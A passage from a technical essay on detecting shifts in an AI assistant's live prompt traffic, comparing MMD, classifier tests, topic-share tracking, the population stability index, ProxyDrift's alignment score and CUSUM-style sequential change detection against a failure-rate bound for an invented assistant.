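| Squared MMD | 0 | 0.00006 | 45,000 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50% | 50.75% | 27,000 |
| Reference prompts whose nearest neighbor is a reference prompt | 50% | 50.2% | 300,000 |
| Medication's share of prompts | 0.5% | 2% | 700 |

With c = 5, the drift would lower MAUVE by less than 0.001. Chance alone lowered it by about 0.04 in Seegmiller and Preum's comparisons of random samples.

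Most of the difficulty comes from ordinary variation among coding, writing and general-information prompts, which a kernel designed for medication would ignore. If k is 1 when both prompts concern medication and 0 otherwise, MMD is the change in medication's share, 0.015. Its square is four times as large as before, and the noise is about 70 times smaller because the other 99.5% of reference prompts no longer add to it. The signal would equal the noise with fewer than 100 prompts per sample.

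### Experiments on images, tables and text

Published comparisons partly support these calculations, though most test much larger changes. In the best-known early comparison, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard image collections by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class, among other changes. They then applied many combinations of methods, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, to samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

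| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on an image classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares of simulated changes that each method detected. The classifier trained on old and new images did badly with small samples, as expected, because it has to learn from them. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected 54% of changes with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. The medication drift affects a smaller share of inputs, 1.5% of prompts.

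The winning method compared the probabilities an existing classifier gave to ten classes, which is more like comparing topics than raw embeddings. But counting only the most likely class for each image worked much worse, detecting 46% of changes with 1,000 images. Many of the simulated changes altered the images but not the mix of classes, so this result is weak evidence about detecting drift in topic shares.

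*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tests a closer parallel to a small, local change by shifting only age, one of 14 columns in a table of census records. MMD with a Gaussian kernel detected almost none of the shifts, even when ages shifted by 20 years. A classifier caught at most 46% of the days with drift, while a test that compared each column separately caught up to 90%.

This result may exaggerate MMD's weakness. The preprocessing steps don't include rescaling, so columns with large numbers, such as capital gains, could have outweighed age. MMD also averaged at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, while a test at the 5% level should average about 1.5, so it was stricter than intended.

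The tests work well on text when nearly everything changes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers on different subjects from the machine-learning conference NIPS, using 138 to 394 papers per test. Their classifier detected the difference in every trial, and MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials. Zakharov and colleagues compared research abstracts written by humans with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the methods they tried seldom missed the difference at moderate sample sizes.

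Zakharov and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the kind of change. On artificial data with 250 points per sample, MMD and a classical test of averages worked best when the average changed. When only the spread changed, their nearest-neighbor test did best and MMD came second.

They then compared a model's internal representations of a prompt with those of its answer, to detect answers with invented facts. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an answer with invented facts above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Across six combinations of model and data, the nearest-neighbor test scored 0.54 to 0.78, MMD 0.53 to 0.73, and the test of averages 0.51 to 0.72. These differences are small, and the task concerns single answers rather than traffic.

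None of these text experiments covers a topic that grows from 0.5% to 2% of prompts. A developer could test this case with little effort by adding medication questions to a sample of old traffic and recording how often each method raises an alarm.

### What embeddings leave out

Song proves that if the embeddings have the same distribution before and after a change, no test that uses only the embeddings can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms, however large the sample.

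Changes in users' intent are the clearest example of drift that embeddings can miss. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" has the same embedding whether the user wants to avoid toxic fumes or make them. Rabanser and colleagues thought that changes lost when data are compressed would rarely happen by accident, but they did not offer their methods as a defence against attackers, who may cause such changes on purpose.

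Embeddings can also be too sensitive to phrasing. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that compares prompts with short statements of how an agent should behave, such as "simplicity over cleverness". The first version separated suitable from unsuitable prompts no better than chance, scoring 0.51 on the same scale as above. The paper attributes this to grammar, because the statements were maxims and the prompts were mostly questions. A later version scored 0.79. A new prompt template could similarly cause a large shift in embeddings while the topics stay the same. An alarm triggered by that shift can still be useful, since a new template can raise the error rate, as in Salem and colleagues' experiment.

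Some multilingual embedding models place translations close together, so a shift from English to Portuguese prompts may barely change the embeddings, even if the assistant fails more often in Portuguese. Other models separate languages so strongly that differences between topics become hard to detect. Most embeddings also have no separate dimension for prompt length.

Long prompts are a particular risk because many embedding models accept only a limited amount of text, and the software often drops the rest. If a user pastes a 3,000-word document and then asks about a drug dose, an embedding of the first 500 words will not include the question.

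An embedding can give too little weight to parts of a text even when the model processes all of it. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words at the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect the change when it used the network's representation at the last word. Averaging the representations of all words avoids this problem, but texts with quite different content can have the same average. Their distance, SOL, keeps the representation of every word and did detect the change. They developed it to evaluate generated text, so its value for monitoring prompts is untested.

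A developer can cover some of these gaps without a better embedding. They can embed the user's latest message separately from any pasted document, and record each prompt's language and length and whether the software cut it short. These steps still don't capture intent, because the text may not reveal it.

### Finding the prompts behind an alarm

MMD and MAUVE each produce one number for all traffic. A classifier also gives each prompt a probability of being live, so the developer can sort prompts by this probability and read the ones at the top. When Rabanser and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their tests indicated that the training and test images differed, even though the split was supposedly random. Many of the top images were sixes, which differed in a real but harmless way. They leaned slightly to the right in the training set and were more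 open and centered in the test set.

These probabilities also connect the classifier to the share-ratio limit. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that a classifier's odds, multiplied by a known constant, estimate how much more common a data point is in one sample than the other. The constant is 1 when the samples are the same size. For medication questions, an ideal classifier would then give a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, which equals medication's share ratio.

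The classifier may also separate kinds of prompt that the topic list combines. In the earlier example, where questions about doses for children grew 12-fold and those about doses for adults doubled, the ideal probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.67. With the prompts sorted by probability, the developer would find the questions about children at the top and could make them a separate topic.

With real data these estimates are noisy, especially for rare prompts. The reference sample contains only 30 questions about doses for children, and the highest of many thousands of probabilities will be partly due to chance. The developer should therefore score only prompts that the classifier was not trained on, and then count the suspected topic in a fresh live window. The prompts with the highest probabilities are also good candidates for grading. Rabanser and colleagues checked their image model's accuracy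 on the images that the classifier most confidently called new. They could tell harmful changes from harmless ones by labeling only roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of the total sample.

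## Tracking topic shares and the population stability index

The share-ratio limit depends on each topic's share of live traffic, which embedding distances do not provide. To get these shares, a developer lists topics, assigns live prompts to them and counts the prompts in each. The developer must then decide which changes in the shares matter. Banks and some monitoring software do this with the *population stability index* (PSI), a single number with fixed thresholds that come from consumer lending.

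### Building the list of topics

One way to draw up the list is to cluster the embeddings of the reference sample. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor from Fiddler AI that does this with k-means. The algorithm places k centers so that points lie close to their nearest center. The monitor stores the centers and each cluster's share of the reference sample, then assigns live texts to the same centers and compares the shares. Because the centers stay fixed, each cluster covers the same kind of text every month.

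In one deployment, the monitor tracked queries typed into the search bar of an online design platform. The reference sample held 500,000 queries, and the live data held 1.3 million over two and a half months. In the fifth week the daily drift score rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. Engineers had changed how the data pipeline handled such queries. Customers wanted to know what each cluster was about, so Gupta and colleagues added sample texts and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words.

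Alternatively, the developer can write the list and have a language model choose from it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which does this for an assistant in Microsoft's office software. Privacy rules keep Microsoft's engineers from reading the prompts, so a language model inside the production system labels them, and only the labels leave the system. The labels cover 21 attributes, including the user's intent, the subject area, the tone and the expected length of the output. Software measures four of the attributes directly, including the prompt's language and word count, and the language model supplies the other 17. If the model returns a label that isn't on the list, the software sends it a description of the error and retries, up to ten times.

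A written list of topics takes more work to apply than clustering, but it lets the developer define topics by risk. Clustering groups prompts with similar embeddings, so it might put questions about children's doses with questions about children's birthday parties.

ProxyDrift can assign several subject areas to one prompt, but the share-ratio limit needs exactly one topic per prompt because the shares must add up to 100%. A request for code that calculates insulin doses could count as coding or as medication, so the developer needs a rule for choosing. Assigning the prompt to the riskier topic seems sensible, as long as the developer applies the same rule to tests and live traffic.

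### How many topics to use

Gupta and colleagues found that their monitor's sensitivity to drift improved little beyond 6 to 10 clusters. They tested the monitor on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, but the changes in these tests were large. In the newsgroup test, for example, 60% of the live posts came from the science category.

Ten clusters would be too few for the invented assistant, because medication questions would probably share a cluster with other subjects. If that cluster held 10% of the tests and medication grew from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, the cluster's share would rise only to 11.4%, a share ratio of 1.14. Gupta and colleagues suggest using as many clusters as possible while keeping enough data in each. That is better advice for a safety bound than the figure of 6 to 10, but even 200 clusters would not guarantee a separate cluster for medication, since k-means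 tends to put its centers where there is a lot of text.

The developer can also combine the two methods by clustering most of the traffic and writing separate definitions for the few topics where a failure would do serious harm.

### Prompts that fit no topic

Either method needs an "other" class, or prompts on new topics will be counted under old ones. ProxyDrift's lists have "Other" for prompts outside the listed values and "Unknown" for prompts the model cannot classify. Keeping these separate is useful because a rise in "Unknown" may only mean that prompts have become shorter or vaguer.

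When topics are clusters, the "other" class holds prompts that are too far from every center. Suppose the cutoff puts the most distant 1% of the reference sample there. Questions about pets' medication, which no test covered, would use up the invented assistant's remaining margin if they reached 0.01% of traffic. Even if all of them landed in "other", that class would grow only from 1% to 1.01%. In a day's million prompts, that is a rise from 10,000 to 10,100, which is no larger than ordinary chance variation.

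The size of "other" is therefore a poor indicator of small new topics, and the developer has to examine the prompts in it. About 1 in 100 of them would concern pets, so a random sample of 500 would include about five. A person or a language model reading the sample could notice the pattern, and clustering the whole class again would make it easier to see. The developer can then add pets as a topic, count it in all traffic and write tests for it.

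A language-model classifier may never put these questions in "other", because "medication" seems to fit them. The topic's definition should limit it to medication for people.

### Classification errors

Classifier errors can hide growth even when they occur at the same rate in the tests and in live traffic. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of medication questions and mislabels 1 in 200 other prompts as medication. Then

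apparent share = 0.9 × true share + 0.005 × (1 − true share)

In the tested mix, medication's apparent share is 0.95%, while its true share is 0.5%. After the drift, the apparent share is 2.29% and the true share is 2%. The apparent ratio of the new share to the old is therefore 2.4, while the true ratio is 4. The apparent ratio would not reach the limit of 2 until medication made up about 1.6% of traffic, when the true ratio would already be 3.1.

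The developer can solve the equation for the true share, but this requires accurate error rates. If people check 1,000 prompts on other topics and find five mislabeled as medication, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. At the upper end, the mislabeled prompts alone would account for more than twice medication's tested share.

A second check is usually more practical. In this example, more than half of the test prompts labeled as medication are about something else. Prompts with that label make up less than 1% of all prompts, so a slower, more careful classifier can check every one. This removes most of the false labels but does not recover the 10% of medication questions that the first classifier missed. If that miss rate stays constant, it cancels out of the share ratio.

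Levit and colleagues looked for classification errors without reading any private prompts. They had a language model write prompts to match given sets of labels, classified those prompts, and compared the new labels with the originals. The classifier usually labeled common emotions correctly but tended to label rare ones, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral". If the same happens with topics, the classifier will undercount the small ones that matter most for the bound. After Levit and colleagues merged similar label values, split broad ones and rewrote definitions, the average mismatch fell from 0.282 to 0.158, on a scale from 0 to 1.

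This procedure can show that the labels are consistent but not that they are right. If the model that writes the prompts and the classifier make the same error about what a label means, the classifier will still return the original label. The developer therefore still needs some prompts that people have labeled.

### Rare but dangerous topics

Some topics are so rare that a sample of live traffic cannot show their growth. Suppose 3 of the invented assistant's 30,000 tests, or 0.01%, concern poisoning emergencies. If their share doubles, a live window of 30,000 prompts will contain about six. But about 8% of such windows would contain six or more even without drift. In a full day's million prompts, the expected count rises from 100 to 200, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

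The developer should therefore count such topics in all traffic, even if a sample is enough for the rest. A lightweight first filter must be very accurate, or its false matches will far outnumber the real ones. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other prompts, it produces 1,000 false matches a day for every 100 real emergencies. The developer can then check those 1,100 prompts a day more carefully.

The reference sample still has only three tests on the topic, which are too few to estimate its original share and provide little information about how often the model fails on it. The developer should write extra tests for a topic like this before launch, whatever its share of traffic.

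### The population stability index

With the shares in hand, the developer could simply look at the largest share ratio. PSI instead combines all topics into one number:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

As before, pᵢ is a topic's tested share and qᵢ is its live share. Both factors are positive if a topic grew and negative if it shrank, so every change increases PSI. For the invented assistant, medication contributes 0.015 × ln 4 = 0.0208. The three topics that shrank together contribute 0.0002, so PSI is 0.021.

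PSI is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from tested to live shares and from live to tested shares. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* identifies this sum as the Jeffreys divergence, which statisticians had used long before banks adopted it.

Banks use PSI to check their scorecards, which are models that estimate how likely a customer is to default on a loan. Du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* that if default means missing three payments within 12 months, a bank has to wait a year to learn whether the scorecard's predictions were right, but it can compare this month's applicants with earlier ones immediately. Similarly, a developer who cannot grade every output can still compare new prompts with earlier ones.

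Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the PSI's name and thresholds to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the bank should rebuild the model. Potgieter and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that practitioners use them without reference to error rates.

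General monitoring software has adopted similar thresholds. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one, but advises users to consider changing the thresholds to reflect the model's performance.

### How large PSI gets by chance

Two samples from the same traffic never have exactly the same shares, so PSI is above zero even without drift. When pᵢ and qᵢ are close, ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is approximately (qᵢ − pᵢ)/pᵢ, which makes PSI approximately Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. This is the chi-square divergence from earlier. For n live prompts and m reference prompts, the chance difference between a topic's two sample shares has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Adding up the squared differences gives the approximation that Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, use at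 eBay:

PSI without drift ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

Here B is the number of topics, and there are B − 1 degrees of freedom because the shares must add up to 100%. The mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so without drift, the average PSI rises with the number of topics and falls with the sample sizes. The table gives the 5% critical value, which PSI exceeds in 5% of comparisons without drift.

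| Prompts in each sample | 4 topics | 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 30,000 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

The invented assistant's PSI of 0.021 counts as stable under Lewis's thresholds, but with 30,000 prompts in each sample it is about 40 times the critical value. With 100 topics and 1,000 prompts in each sample, PSI averages 0.2 even without drift, so anyone applying those thresholds would investigate almost every time.

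These critical values assume independent prompts. If the same users contribute many prompts to both samples, the developer should multiply the critical value by the design effect.

When the reference shares are exact, 1/m in the formula should be zero. eBay, for example, uses PSI to check that its software divides users evenly among 100 buckets before an experiment, so the intended share of each bucket is exactly 1%. On 306 real experiments with no known fault, the PSI test raised no false alarms, while Pearson's chi-square test, a standard alternative, raised 31. This difference probably has little to do with PSI itself. Nie and colleagues treated the intended shares as a sample as large as the real one, which doubles the critical value. When they treated them as a sample seven times as large as the real one, which brings the critical value close to the correct one, the PSI test raised false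 alarms in about 1% of the same experiments.

A developer who wants to know whether traffic has changed since the tests were sampled needs both terms in the formula, because the tests and the live traffic are both random samples. The developer can instead use the limit based on test counts, which compares live traffic with the tests actually run. Those counts are fixed, so only the live sample adds noise.

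If the formula is in doubt, the developer can simulate the critical value. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw many artificial samples from the reference shares, compute the PSI of each, and take the value that 5% of the PSI values exceed.

PSI becomes infinite when a topic has no prompts on one side, because it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* proposes adding one imaginary item, spread evenly over all categories, to the data inside the logarithm. This makes PSI finite, but it also removes a warning that was useful for a safety bound. With 30,000 prompts on each side, an untested topic at 0.01% of live traffic adds less than 0.001 to the corrected index, even though it uses up the invented assistant's whole margin.

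### Thresholds that depend on the sample size

Potgieter and colleagues tested Lewis's upper threshold of 0.25 in simulations with ten equally common categories. With 50 borrowers and no change in the population, PSI reached the threshold in 24% of trials. With 500 borrowers and a true PSI of 0.1, it did so in only 0.03% of trials. They present both results as failures. The first clearly is, but the second may not be, because a large sample estimates PSI accurately and a true PSI of 0.1 should rarely produce an estimate of 0.25. Whether the bank should have acted depends on how much harm a PSI of 0.1 does, which the simulation did not measure.

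They propose replacing PSI with the chi-square divergence, which they name the Population Resemblance Statistic, and replacing the fixed thresholds with ones that depend on the sample size and the number of categories. The user chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share. For a given δ, they work out the worst combination of changes and the distribution of the statistic in that case. There are then two thresholds:

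- Above the upper threshold, the bank rebuilds the model. In their examples, a population that has moved by δ exceeds this threshold at most 5% of the time.
- Below the lower threshold, the bank carries on. A population that has moved by 2δ in the worst combination falls below it 10% of the time.

Between the two, the bank monitors more closely. The method tests whether a change is too large, rather than whether anything changed. A test for any change becomes hypersensitive in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a shift from 50% to 50.5% male customers, which is highly significant with 100,000 customers in each sample but of no practical interest.

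However, the recommended formula makes δ proportional to the standard error of a share, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 30,000 live prompts and the usual settings, the invented assistant's δ would be about 0.03 percentage points, and the upper threshold about 0.0003. When coding rises from 40% to 44% of traffic on weekdays, the statistic is 0.0067, so the method would trigger a rebuild every weekday.

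The developer could choose a larger tolerance based on the promised failure rate, but this method uses an absolute tolerance, and the bound requires a relative one. A tolerance of half a percentage point would allow medication to double from 0.5% to 1%, but it would allow coding to grow only from 40% to 40.5%, even though coding could reach 80% without breaking the promise.

### What PSI can show about the bound

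The table applies PSI and the share-ratio limit to several changes in the invented assistant's traffic. In the fourth row, coding falls from 40% to 25% while writing rises from 35% to 50%. In the other rows, one topic grows and the rest shrink proportionally.

| Change in traffic | PSI | Lewis's thresholds | Largest share ratio | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication rises to 1% | 0.0035 | No action | 2 | 2 in 10,000 |
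| Coding rises to 44% | 0.0066 | No action | 1.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Medication rises to 2% | 0.021 | No action | 4 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Writing replaces some coding | 0.124 | Investigate | 1.43 | 1.43 in 10,000 |
| Medication rises to 4.8% | 0.10 | Investigate | 9.7 | 9.7 in 10,000 |

PSI and the limit rank these changes very differently. The swap between coding and writing has six times the PSI of the rise in medication to 2%, but of the two, only the rise in medication can push the failure rate above the promised 2 in 10,000. By the time medication has grown enough for PSI to reach the threshold of 0.10, the limit is almost five times the promised rate.

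Setting the critical value by sample size does not fix this, because with 30,000 prompts in each sample, every change in the table is statistically significant, including the weekday rise in coding.

A low enough PSI does guarantee that the bound's promise holds. Every term in PSI is zero or positive, so no topic's term can exceed the total. A topic with tested share p and share ratio w contributes p × (w − 1) × ln w. If w were above 2, this would be more than p × ln 2. Therefore, no share ratio exceeds 2 as long as

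PSI ≤ smallest tested share × ln 2

For the invented assistant this is 0.005 × 0.693 = 0.0035, about a thirtieth of Lewis's lower threshold. A developer could use 0.0035 as a quick check, but the weekly cycle in coding exceeds it, and the developer then has to look at the individual share ratios anyway.

The same inequality suggests why 0.10 may have worked tolerably in banking. Du Pisanie and colleagues say that scorecard groups are often similar in size. With ten equal groups, a PSI below 0.10 means no group has grown by a factor of more than about 2.2. Default rates of 1% to 10% are also common, so banks seldom deal with failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

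The largest relative change in any category's share, a measure proposed by du Pisanie and Visagie, fits the bound much better than the other alternatives that du Pisanie and colleagues review. For a growing topic, it equals the share ratio minus one. The user sets the threshold according to how serious an error would be. For the invented assistant, a threshold of 1 would match the re-evaluation rule, since a shrinking topic can't change by more than 100% and so would never exceed it. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that small groups trigger this measure more easily. That is appropriate for the bound when the growth is real, but small groups also trigger it more easily by chance. In their simulation of a stable population with 10,000 customers, one category's share appeared to change by 15%.

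They also propose a new measure, a weighted average of standardized changes, and suggest acting when it exceeds 0.1. Each category's weight is its original share, so small topics barely affect the score. The rise in medication to 2% scores only 0.012, well below the threshold, even though it is the dangerous change for this bound. The swap between coding and writing scores 0.23 and would trigger action, although it is safe for this bound.

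PSI is still useful for tracking how much the overall mix changes, especially across many attributes such as language or prompt length. Developers can use it to see where to look, but they should base the decision to re-evaluate on the share ratios.

### How ProxyDrift scores a test set

ProxyDrift measures the gap between a test set and live traffic with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. Gupta and colleagues use the closely related Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let M be the average of the tested shares P and the live shares Q. Then

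distance = √( [½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)] / ln 2 )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result lies between 0 and 1. As in MAUVE, mixing the shares keeps it finite when a topic is missing from one side.

Levit and colleagues chose this distance because it reacts strongly when a category that is common in live traffic is missing from the tests. It reacts much less when the missing category is rare. An untested topic at 0.01% of traffic gives a distance of only 0.007. Like PSI, it also ranks the invented assistant's two main cases in the wrong order for the bound, giving 0.059 for the rise in medication prompts and 0.149 for the swap between coding and writing.

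Since such values are hard to interpret, ProxyDrift converts each one into an alignment score:

score = 1 − distance / (average distance after shuffling)

The software shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times to obtain the average, and replaces negative scores with zero. A score of 1 means that the shares are identical. The overall score is a weighted average across attributes, with more weight on attributes that experts consider important and less on those that largely repeat information in others. Levit and colleagues label scores of at least two thirds "good" and scores below one third "bad".

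They applied the score to prompts asking the assistant to create Excel files, using a week of live traffic from April 2026. Microsoft's old test set, assembled by hand to cover the product's functions, scored 0.284. A new set of about 1,000 artificial prompts scored 0.917, but this is mainly a check that the generator worked, since it drew the prompts from the live shares.

The assistant did worse on the matched set. Its average grade from a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 3.71 for accuracy and from 3.85 to 3.44 for reliability. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set had inflated the scores. This is plausible, but the new prompts, unlike the old ones, were machine-written, which could have raised or lowered the grades. In a separate test on document requests, another language model could not reliably tell artificial prompts from real ones without guidance,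 and was right 65% of the time when told what to look for. Because the grades are averages, they also do not show how often the assistant failed badly.

The score compares one attribute at a time, so it can miss differences in how attributes combine. A simpler generator that chose each attribute independently still scored 0.897, even though it could produce implausible combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone. The score could also miss a rise in medication questions from parents if the overall shares of medication questions and of parents stayed the same.

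Levit and colleagues' "chance-corrected" score uses a correction that shuffles percentages among categories, for example by giving coding's 40% to medication. This shows how far apart two unrelated lists of shares would be. It does not control false alarms, because the false-alarm rate depends on how far apart two samples from the same traffic would be. That distance depends on the number of prompts, which the score's formula does not include.

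When medication prompts rise to 2% of the invented assistant's traffic, the score is 0.86, which counts as "good", whether the developer measured it on a thousand prompts or a million. Two random samples of 100 prompts from the unchanged tested mix would score only about 0.8 on average. Small samples with no drift would therefore score worse, on average, than drift that may have quadrupled the failure rate. To control false alarms, the developer can run a permutation test on the same labels, shuffling whole prompts between the two samples instead of percentages between topics.

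## Testing for a change as prompts arrive

A developer who compares each live window separately with the reference sample discards the evidence from earlier windows. A small rise in a topic's share may never be detectable in a single window, but evidence of it accumulates over many windows.

Suppose the invented assistant's developer labels 10,000 randomly chosen prompts a day, and medication questions grow from 0.5% to 0.6% of traffic. The expected daily count rises from 50 to 60, which is within ordinary daily variation. If the developer accepts one false alarm in 10,000 days, it must set the daily alarm at 79 medication questions. At the new share, a count that high occurs on about 1 day in 90, so detecting the change takes three months on average. A procedure that combines evidence across days detects it in about 20 days without raising the false alarm rate.

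Engineers call the single-window method a Shewhart chart. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that it loses information by ignoring past observations, which matters most when the change is small. The method works well for large jumps. For example, if medication questions jumped straight to 2% of traffic, the first day's count would be about 200.

### A running sum of evidence

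The CUSUM procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, gives each prompt a score and keeps a running sum of the scores. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of such a prompt after the change divided by its probability before. For a rise in medication's share from 0.5% to 2%, the scores are

medication question: ln(0.02/0.005) = 1.386

any other prompt: ln(0.98/0.995) = −0.0152

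After each prompt, the developer adds its score and resets the sum to zero if it has become negative:

Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + score of prompt n, 0), starting from W₀ = 0

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. While medication's share is 0.5%, the average score is −0.0082, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 2%, the average score is +0.0128, and the sum climbs. The reset to zero is essential because without it, a month of 30 million prompts at the 0.5% share would take the sum to about −245,000, and after a change the sum would have to climb all the way back before it could reach b.

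The next table shows six steps. To keep the arithmetic short, the developer updates the sum after every 500 prompts, so a batch with k medication questions scores 1.386k − 0.0152(500 − k). The share of medication questions rises to 2% after the third batch.

| Batch | Medication questions | Batch score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | −4.8 | 0 |
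| 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

With a threshold of 18.4, the alarm sounds after the sixth batch, 1,500 prompts after the change. To reach the threshold, a single batch would have needed 19 medication questions, nearly twice the number expected at the new share.

### Average run length and detection delay

The *average run length* is the expected number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both. Xie and colleagues show this with a simulated change too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, but a threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm 388 observations before the change.

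According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), CUSUM's average run length grows in proportion to e^b, while its delay is about b divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. This divergence is the average score per prompt after the change, so dividing the threshold by it gives the time the sum takes to climb. Setting b to the logarithm of the desired average run length gives

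delay ≈ ln(average run length) / (Kullback–Leibler divergence)

For an average run length of 100 million prompts, or 100 days of the invented assistant's traffic, the threshold is ln(100,000,000) ≈ 18.4. The table assumes that the developer labels every prompt and knows the new share in advance.

| Medication rises from 0.5% to | Divergence | Delay in prompts | Delay at a million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
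| 2% | 0.0128 | 1,400 | 2 minutes |
| 1% | 0.0019 | 9,500 | 14 minutes |
| 0.6% | 0.000094 | 195,000 | 4.7 hours |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so a longer run length makes false alarms rarer with little extra delay. For a rise to 2%, making the average run length ten times as long adds only about 180 prompts to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay far more.

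According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when the required average run length is long. Xie and colleagues cite later proofs that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of delay.

These results assume independent observations, but prompts depend on one another. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops. A single script that sends 14 medication questions in quick succession would add 19.4 to the sum, enough to trigger the alarm on its own. Dividing every score by the design effect is a rough remedy. With the earlier design effect of 3.7, the delay in detecting a rise to 2% would grow from 1,400 to about 5,300 prompts.

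### Choosing which rise to look for

To use CUSUM, the developer must choose a new share to test for, and a poor guess can make the test nearly useless. If the developer tunes it to detect a rise to 2% but medication prompts reach only 1% of traffic, the average score is negative, at −0.0012. The sum keeps returning to zero even though the share ratio has reached 2, the limit for re-evaluation. With these scores, the sum tends to climb only when medication prompts exceed 1.08% of traffic.

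Tuning CUSUM to the smallest rise that matters is much safer. With scores for a rise to 1%, the sum climbs whenever medication's share of prompts exceeds 0.72%. If that share jumps to 2%, detection takes about 2,100 prompts instead of 1,400, so guessing too low adds only a small delay.

This version also detects gradual drift. In the earlier example, where medication's share of prompts grows steadily from 0.5% to 2% over six months, the alarm would sound after six or seven weeks, when the share is about 0.7%. The share doesn't reach 1% until the end of the third month, so the developer would have about six weeks to write and run more tests. The drawback is that a lasting rise to 0.8% would also trigger the alarm, even though the bound would still hold.

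### Shiryaev–Roberts sums and mixtures

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure makes it easier to test for several new shares at once. Imagine that before every prompt a new gambler arrives with $1 and starts betting that medication has risen to 2%. The gambler reinvests everything each time. A medication question multiplies the money by 4, its likelihood ratio, and any other prompt multiplies it by 0.985. The gamblers' total is

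Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × (likelihood ratio of prompt n), starting from R₀ = 0

If the first prompt is about coding and the second about medication, the total is 0.985 and then 1.985 × 4 = 7.94.

While medication's share is 0.5%, every bet is fair, because 0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 ≈ 1. One dollar enters the game per prompt, so the gamblers hold $n on average after n prompts. If the alarm sounds when their total reaches $100 million, the average run length must therefore be at least 100 million prompts.

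The CUSUM statistic is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money in the same game. The richest gambler can't have more money than all the gamblers combined, so a CUSUM threshold of ln(100 million) gives the same guarantee. The two procedures also have almost the same detection delay when the average run length is long.

If the new share is unknown, each gambler can split the dollar equally among bets on 0.75%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The developer does this by computing four Shiryaev–Roberts sums, one for each share, and averaging them. The guarantee still holds because an average of fair bets is fair. The average is at least a quarter of the largest sum, so its logarithm is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 lower, and detecting a rise to 2% takes at most about 110 extra prompts.

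### Learning what to bet on

Mixtures over shares still require a list of topics. Kernel methods instead compare the embeddings of recent prompts with reference embeddings, usually by computing MMD over a sliding window. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) reviews several of these methods and notes that their performance depends on settings such as window length and block size. The growth of one small topic barely changes MMD, so a short window would almost certainly miss the rise in medication prompts to 2%.

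When a developer tests many possible change times, the largest test statistic tends to be higher by chance, even if the prompts have not changed. Song warns that a threshold set for one chosen date may not control false alarms if the developer picks the most suspicious date after seeing the results.

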